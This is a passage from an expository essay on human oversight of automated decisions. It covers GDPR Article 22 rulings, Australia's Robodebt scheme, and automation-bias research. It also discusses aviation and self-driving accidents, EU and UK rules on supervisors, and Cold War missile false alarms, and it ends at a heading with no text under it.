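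So whether a score counts as the decision depends on what the lender does with it. If a bank's software rejects everyone who scores below 90 and staff hardly ever reverse it, the agency has in effect decided. If loan officers consider the score alongside an applicant's income and savings, and often lend to people with low scores, the agency has probably only informed them. The phrase "draws strongly" leaves many cases between these two unsettled. It also makes the agency's legal duties depend on the habits of customers it does not control, though SCHUFA is better placed than an applicant to find out about those habits.

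The judgment addresses the Commission's 1992 concern better than the text of Article 22 does. The law still applies to a machine's output when an organisation has a person repeat it.

A second case concerned the kind of explanation OQ had wanted. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK, by automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the agency resisted giving CK more information, citing trade secrecy.

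On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. An agency could say, for instance, that the customer would have passed with two more years at the same address. If the agency claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A national law may not exclude such information from disclosure as a general rule.

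This partly provides what Buchanan wanted in 1976, a program whose line of reasoning people can question. But CK could receive an accurate explanation and still not get a phone. An explanation helps most when the data are wrong or the criterion is hard to defend.

### Robodebt

Australia had no equivalent of Article 22. Its social security law allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used that power to find people who had been overpaid benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

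The scheme compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the tax office's figure for the whole year. When the two did not match and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

This produces false debts for anyone with irregular work. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and properly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the annual earnings of A$26,000 across the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and demands repayment, although the person reported everything correctly.

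Before the scheme, a compliance officer investigated such mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report, the department had made about 20,000 of these checks a year and expected to make about 783,000 under the new system in 2016–17. It could reach that number only by dropping the officer's investigation. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old, and some never received the letter asking for them.

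In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. Two mothers had told the commission that their sons killed themselves while facing such debts.

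According to the commission's figures, the scheme also lost A$565 million. It cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, when the government had counted on savings of about A$4.7 billion.

Robodebt is good evidence that removing a human check can do great harm, because the officers had been gathering the evidence that the averages lacked. It is weaker evidence about machines that nobody understands, because the calculation was a simple division by 26, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not permit debts calculated this way. Some officers had also used averaging before the scheme began, though on a far smaller scale. Later versions of the scheme gave staff a larger role, but the department kept raising debts from averages until November 2019.

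Article 22 might not have stopped the scheme. A parliament could have authorised the automated decisions by statute, with a right to ask for human review as the safeguard. Recipients in Australia already had rights of appeal. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Human review helped the people who asked for it, but the department kept sending demands to everyone else.

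### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that laws of this kind may themselves do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from several countries, including the GDPR, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful", for example by mandating training or an algorithm that officials can understand.

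Green first objected that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it, suggest that people often fail to notice an algorithm's errors. When they do overrule it, they are often wrong. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed either problem.

He also objected that the policies let an agency make an unreliable algorithm look acceptable for a serious purpose by pointing to the official who reviews each result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who may have had little chance of catching the mistake.

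Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the justification before the agency could start. These requirements would probably have stopped Robodebt if the agency had had to disclose its legal advice.

Several scholars accept much of Green's evidence but draw different conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many reasons besides catching errors. A person may be there to take responsibility, give reasons, slow the process down or treat the individual with respect. If the purpose is respect, experiments on accuracy don't show that the person has failed. This defence has something in common with Weizenbaum's moral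 argument. However, the law should not count someone who is there only to show respect as a safeguard against false debts.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, lists four things a supervisor needs to succeed: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and suitable intentions. On this view, Green's evidence counts more against badly designed oversight jobs than against oversight in general. An official with a quota and ninety seconds per case does not meet these conditions, but a compliance officer who can telephone an employer may well meet them.

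Green's critics are right that the quality of a check depends on how an organisation arranges it. But most of the laws he surveyed require the check without requiring evidence that it works, and his critics' replies don't give agencies a reason to spend money on a good one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, is a later attempt to specify what supervisors need.

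### Britain relaxes the rule

Green wanted to add a stricter test to the human check, but the British government loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, replaced Article 22 in the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU.

The new British rules let an organisation make most solely automated decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data, informs the person, and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These decisions no longer have to fit one of three exceptions. The general ban still applies to significant decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. The change therefore gives much more new freedom to a lender that automatically refuses applicants because of their income and repayment history than to an employer whose software rejects candidates partly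 because of their health records.

The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", putting into law what European authorities had said in guidance. The act's main effect is to move protection from before the decision to after it, where it does little for people who do not complain.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposed wording for Article 22, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dropped the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and listed the conditions under which an organisation may take them. The three exceptions remained, but the one for contracts would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken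 otherwise than by solely automated means".

That clause affects when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. If a bank employee could properly assess a loan application, one can argue that automating the decision is not necessary, and that the bank therefore needs the applicant's consent or a law that authorises it. Under the Commission's wording, the bank could automate the decision without either. The proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs of the article, so the applicant could still have asked for human intervention afterwards.

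The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, at first rejected the change. Its February 2026 draft deleted the new Article 22 and its explanatory recital, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the matter.

They reopened it within two months. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that brought back an amendment in a milder form. It kept the GDPR's prohibition, language of a right and three exceptions unchanged. It moved the Commission's point about contracts to a recital, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Recitals guide judges in interpreting a law but cannot override its articles, so the move weakens the Commission's change without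 removing it. A court deciding what "necessary" means is still likely to consult the recital.

The governments had hoped to settle their position at the end of June. Germany and seven other states asked for more time, as the industry association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus*, and the item came off the agenda. That same week, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report. It largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

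The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe the position's GDPR provisions on personal data, research and breach reports but do not mention Article 22, so they leave unclear whether the April compromise survived. The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the Council and the Parliament adopt a common text, Article 22 applies in its original form, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

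## Why people supervise automation badly

Article 22 of the GDPR and similar laws depend on a person who can catch a computer's mistakes. Airlines came to depend on such people much earlier, as autopilots took over more of the flying and pilots spent more of their time monitoring them. Airlines select and train pilots carefully, and a pilot who misses a mistake may die. Even so, researchers concluded around 1980 that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and that automation tends to make them worse at it.

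### The warning from the cockpit

By the end of the 1970s, engineers had the microprocessors to automate much of what an airline crew did. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA thought the question was now whether engineers should automate a task, rather than whether they could. They suspected that cockpits might already be too automated.

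Some of the evidence came from accident reports. In March 1979 a twin-propeller Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. If an engine lost power, the device turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. A broken hose set it off on the right side, where the engine was running normally. This led the crew to shut down the wrong engine, the left one, and the plane came down in the Pacific.

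In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet approaching Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. They flew into the ground even though an altitude chime had sounded, the night was clear and all the instruments were in front of them.

Wiener and Curry also heard from airline training departments that pilots were losing their flying skills. One training manager had doubled the en-route training for good first officers who moved to the older Boeing 707 after as little as eight months on a highly automated jet. Some pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. By 1980, no accident report had listed lost flying skill as a cause.

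A fairly reliable machine might be more dangerous than an unreliable one. Operators expect an unreliable machine to fail and get used to dealing with it, and they seldom have to step in when a machine is nearly perfect. But they come to trust a fairly reliable machine, and are out of practice when it fails.

Wiener and Curry saw benefits in automation. They wrote that crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically because of an alarm, required by Congress in 1974, that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. They also expected automation to save large amounts of fuel. They called it unrealistic to halt cockpit automation until researchers fully understood its effects, and asked designers to proceed carefully and watch for trouble in training and in service. Unlike Weizenbaum, who had wanted to reserve certain tasks for people on principle, they would have given any task to a machine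 if that made the whole flight safer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that the trouble starts with how engineers divide the work. They regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. In a chemical plant, for example, a computer may hold temperature and pressure steady all year while the operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong.

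Operators lose manual skill when they only watch an automated process. An experienced operator can change a setting with a few movements and have the process settle smoothly at the new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After several years of only watching, an experienced operator may be inexperienced again, and when something goes wrong he cannot easily tell whether the cause is faulty equipment or his own clumsy handling.

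Knowledge of the process fades in the same way, because people learn it by using it and seeing the results. Many supervisors of the early 1980s had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Laboratory studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

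Operators therefore have to take over when doing so is hardest. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such chance to prepare. He also has less skill than average at a time when he needs more, because something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work.

Bainbridge added that a supervisor often cannot check the computer. The company installed it because it makes certain decisions faster and better than people do, so the operator has little basis for overruling it. She called this "an impossible task". This part of her argument is less general than the rest. It applies to an operator who would have to recalculate an optimal mixture every second, but not to the Eastern crew, who could have seen from the altimeter that they were descending.

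Norbert Wiener had warned that a person may lack the time or information to intervene. Bainbridge added that automation also removes the practice that good intervention depends on. She pointed out that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never get to practise on the job.

Some of her remedies were simple, such as having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She also suggested that designers make automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that corrects for a growing fault hides the fault until it is out of control. Designers could also have the computer work at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, even if that made it less efficient. She wrote that if a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response has to be automatic. If engineers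 cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

### Measuring automation bias

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies of operators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing the same simulated flying task with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives fuller details of what appears to be the same experiment.

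Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on the map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

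The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on their screen.

According to the 1999 abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the twelve events where the aid failed, but in the NASA report, students with the aid did better over the whole task, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those twelve events and about eleven more on the other 88. The aid is worth having if all the events matter equally, but it may not be if one of the twelve is an engine fire.

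The students were not pilots and faced no consequences for mistakes, and a cockpit instrument that failed on 12% of events would not stay in service. But professionals make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which airline pilots received a false engine-fire message. The pilots knew of five other signs of a fire they could check. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

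Wrong suggestions from automated systems can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

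Many more people now supervise automation because they use AI systems that write software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed automatic checks on two, and contained a defect that the checks did not catch on the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

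Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Self-rated advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

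That last comparison rests on very few people. The study also had no group working without the agent, so unlike the 1999 experiment, it cannot show that the machine made anyone less vigilant. It does show that a confident sign-off is weak evidence that the code works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of professional developers, criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and high-level theory. Accidents are a useful supplement because investigators reconstruct what experienced people did when the consequences were real.

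### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. When the plane's nose was already high, the engine housings added lift that made it easier to pitch up further. US rules do not allow the controls to become lighter in this way as a plane approaches a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing met the requirement with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It worked in four steps:

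1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about nine seconds to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could interrupt this with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

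The plane had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. In Boeing's first design, MCAS also needed a signal from a sensor measuring the force of a manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the second signal and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees. After that change, one faulty vane could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

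On 29 October 2018 a miscalibrated vane on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high and set off MCAS. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times after leaving Jakarta, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The plane dived into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. A false reading set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

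The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS's extension to low speeds. Pilots of earlier 737s could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator sessions.

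Boeing relied on pilots as the safeguard against an MCAS failure, assuming they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and respond within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other warnings that a failed vane produces. In both crashes, the control column shook in a false stall warning, and the pilots had conflicting speed and altitude readings.

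Boeing's defenders have put more of the blame on the pilots, because another crew survived the same fault on the Lion Air plane's previous flight. That crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, who knew of the procedure because Boeing had circulated it after the first crash, also cut the power. But the engines were still near take-off thrust, and by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

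The crashes are poor evidence of automation bias, since both crews tried to counteract the automation. They fit Bainbridge's argument about people taking over from automation much better. Boeing left the pilots to diagnose a failed sensor, a task its engineers had not automated, and withheld the knowledge they needed to do it.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with changes to its software and a requirement that pilots practise in a simulator. MCAS now compares the two vanes and does not operate if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and never more strongly than pilots can counter with the control column.

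A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The act gave the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and ordered a review of what manufacturers and regulators assume about pilots' responses. It also required new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps pilots see which warning matters most. Congress later exempted two more versions of the MAX from this requirement, on condition that Boeing made other improvements. The crash investigations prompted the law, which addresses problems that Wiener and Curry had described forty years earlier, though no influence from their work is documented.

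### Air France 447 and the Tempe crash

The crash of Air France Flight 447 comes closer to the kind of accident Wiener and Curry had not yet found, one caused by lost skill. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, and the plane could probably have flown on if the crew had kept its pitch and engine power steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed until it stalled. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

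French investigators found that the two co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The design of the stall warning also misled them. It cut out when the measured speed became very low, so it stopped while the pilot held the nose up and started again when he lowered it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change erased the record of her movement. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the car maker's own emergency braking. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had almost nothing to do but watch. She had been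 looking at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the operators in each car from two to one and did too little to check that they were watching the road. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her case clearly illustrates Green's complaint that human oversight lets organisations shift blame onto the person they put in charge of the machine.

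### The safety record

Flying has nevertheless become far safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that airlines worldwide had about one passenger death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, which includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the rate was about one per 13.7 million. Airbus's accident statistics also show a lower rate of fatal accidents for jets whose computers keep the pilot within safe limits than for the previous generation. However, Airbus sells such jets, and newer planes also benefit from other improvements.

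These figures are good evidence against the view that airlines should have kept flying by hand. They also count against Wiener and Curry's suspicion that automation had passed its best level by 1980, since the death rate kept falling as cockpits became much more automated. It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to automation, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades.

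But Bainbridge's argument was about the failures that remain, and she did not claim that automation causes more accidents than it prevents. Total accidents can fall even if crews handle the remaining failures badly, just as the students with the aid did better overall but worse when it failed. The airline record also doesn't transfer easily to other fields. Airlines put two trained pilots in the cockpit, test them regularly in simulators, and learn from published accident investigations. An official who reviews benefit decisions, or a programmer who approves an AI agent's code, usually has none of these safeguards.

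### What the EU asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to make supervisors more capable. It covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, overrule it, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The article uses the term "automation bias", which comes from research on cockpits, so in this case the influence of that research on the law is documented. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

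The experiments suggest that knowing about automation bias helps only a little. In a second study in the NASA report, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, on nearly the same flying task. Students who had automation bias explained to them followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid was silent. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding a second person.

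The result for pairs matters because Article 14, with some exceptions, bars anyone from acting on an identification by remote facial recognition until two people have separately confirmed it. The students in the experiment worked side by side, however, so the legal safeguard may work better than the one tested.

A stop button is useful when stopping is safe. An employer can switch off a hiring program and read the applications, but as Bainbridge noted, a plane in the air has to be stabilised. Vasquez had a brake pedal but no reason to press it until a second before the crash. Aircraft and cars come mainly under EU laws other than the AI Act. The Act exempts military systems, but operators of weapons face the same problem and have less time to act.

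Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the part of the Digital Omnibus package that deals with the AI Act entered into force a few days earlier and delayed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

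### Britain takes the driver off watch

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is based on the assumption that people will not supervise well. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the self-driving system is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving by the car but still has to insure it. Responsibility for the driving passes to a company that the government has approved for that purpose, usually the manufacturer or software developer.

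The act largely follows a 2022 report by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which noted that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it. Research on supervision therefore influenced the act, though this does not show that Bainbridge's paper did.

The approach gives the company a reason to fix the software, whereas Uber could leave the blame with its operator. Some authorised cars will still be able to prompt the user-in-charge to resume driving, whose immunity ends once the time allowed for this runs out. The act requires a clear signal, enough time to respond and a safe outcome if nobody responds. But a person who has spent an hour reading must then work out what the traffic is doing, and may be out of practice after several years of being driven.

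A test car like Uber's would not have qualified, because nobody had shown that it could drive safely without supervision. Ordinary driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road, don't qualify either. Their drivers stay fully responsible, and the act mainly helps them by banning marketing that suggests their cars can drive themselves. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

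## Computers and nuclear war

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both relied on computers to detect a missile attack, because people could not analyse satellite and radar data quickly enough. Officers then had a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real. Computers wrongly reported attacks in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and each time the people on duty recognised the mistake. American officials took this as evidence that human supervision worked. Some computer scientists were more struck by how much depended on systems nobody could test in a real war.

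### The American false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, collected the sensor data and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, intended for a test, appeared on the live displays at all four. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

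Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo, which William Odom, a military aide at the White House, forwarded with a note headed *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, so officers there noticed the discrepancy within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, but Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's version is probably more accurate because he had the military's reports, though he also had a reason to sound reassuring.

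NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip at NORAD caused the next alarms. NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the chip, which was in the computer that composed these messages, began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles. Shortly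 afterwards, according to Brown's account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), it showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly landed already.

Two senators investigated. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the warning:

1. The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
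2. The numbers did not follow any pattern that an attack would produce.
3. Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

Even so, SAC took 33 minutes to end its alert, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. When NORAD ran the same equipment three days later to find the fault, the twos came back and SAC again sent its crews to their planes.

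The senators concluded that the country had not come close to launching nuclear weapons, and that Americans depended on computers but were "not controlled by them". The GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Brown told Carter that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers, but that the human safeguards had worked well. NORAD changed the format of its line checks, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before alerting crews.

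One story from these alarms does not fit the official accounts well. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, former CIA head Robert Gates recounts what Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980, which fits better with a call at 3 a.m. The story is second-hand, but someone far from the sensors could plausibly have been told the number of missiles without the duty officers' doubts about it.

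### Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he distrusted the system, which had only recently entered service. Ground radars did not confirm an attack, though they could not have detected missiles until some minutes later. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

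He made this judgment at a tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Since 1981, the KGB had treated giving warning of a Western nuclear strike as its main objective, according to a speech by its chairman published by the National Security Archive (2018).

There is little doubt about the alarm itself, but what Petrov did and thought is known mainly from his own recollections and those of a retired Soviet commander, who made the incident public in the 1990s. Petrov said in interviews that he had been far from certain. It is also unclear whether he prevented a war, although many retellings say he did. He could not launch anything himself, and if he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it and whether to wait for the radars. He removed a serious risk at one stage of the process, but nobody knows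 what would have happened at the later stages.

### Launch on warning

The time available for such judgments depends on how a government plans to respond to a warning. *Launch on warning* means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate once there is no doubt that it happened.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes how the warning system uses that time. A satellite can detect the burning engine within seconds, and computers process its data within minutes. Radars can confirm the attack about halfway through the flight. Officers then have to confer and reach the president, and any order has to reach the missile crews before the warheads arrive. According to Gates, Brzezinski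 thought this left the president three to seven minutes to decide. Missiles from submarines close to the coast arrive sooner, leaving even less time.

The United States put an option to "launch under attack" into its war plan in the late 1970s. Governments wanted this option because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, so a country that waited might lose its land-based force. Odom objected in a 1979 memo, since published by the National Security Archive, that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would strike empty Soviet silos.

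Wright, a physicist, later argued that the option adds nothing to deterrence. Even if Russia destroyed all 450 land-based missiles the United States had in 2015, American submarines would still carry about 1,050 warheads, and a Russian leader who was not deterred by those would be unlikely to be deterred by 1,500. Officials have usually answered that a president should have as many options as possible, and that putting missiles back on alert in a crisis could start a race. Wright replied that a government that gave up the option altogether would have no reason to put missiles back on alert. His argument is persuasive as long as the submarines stay hidden and can receive orders, but planners have to consider that they might not.

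In the 1980s the Soviet Union, worried about losing its leaders as well as its missiles, built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the whole missile force. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since retaliation no longer depended on leaders acting before they died. It also left the final decision to those officers, who could learn about the outside world only from their instruments.

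### Borning and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

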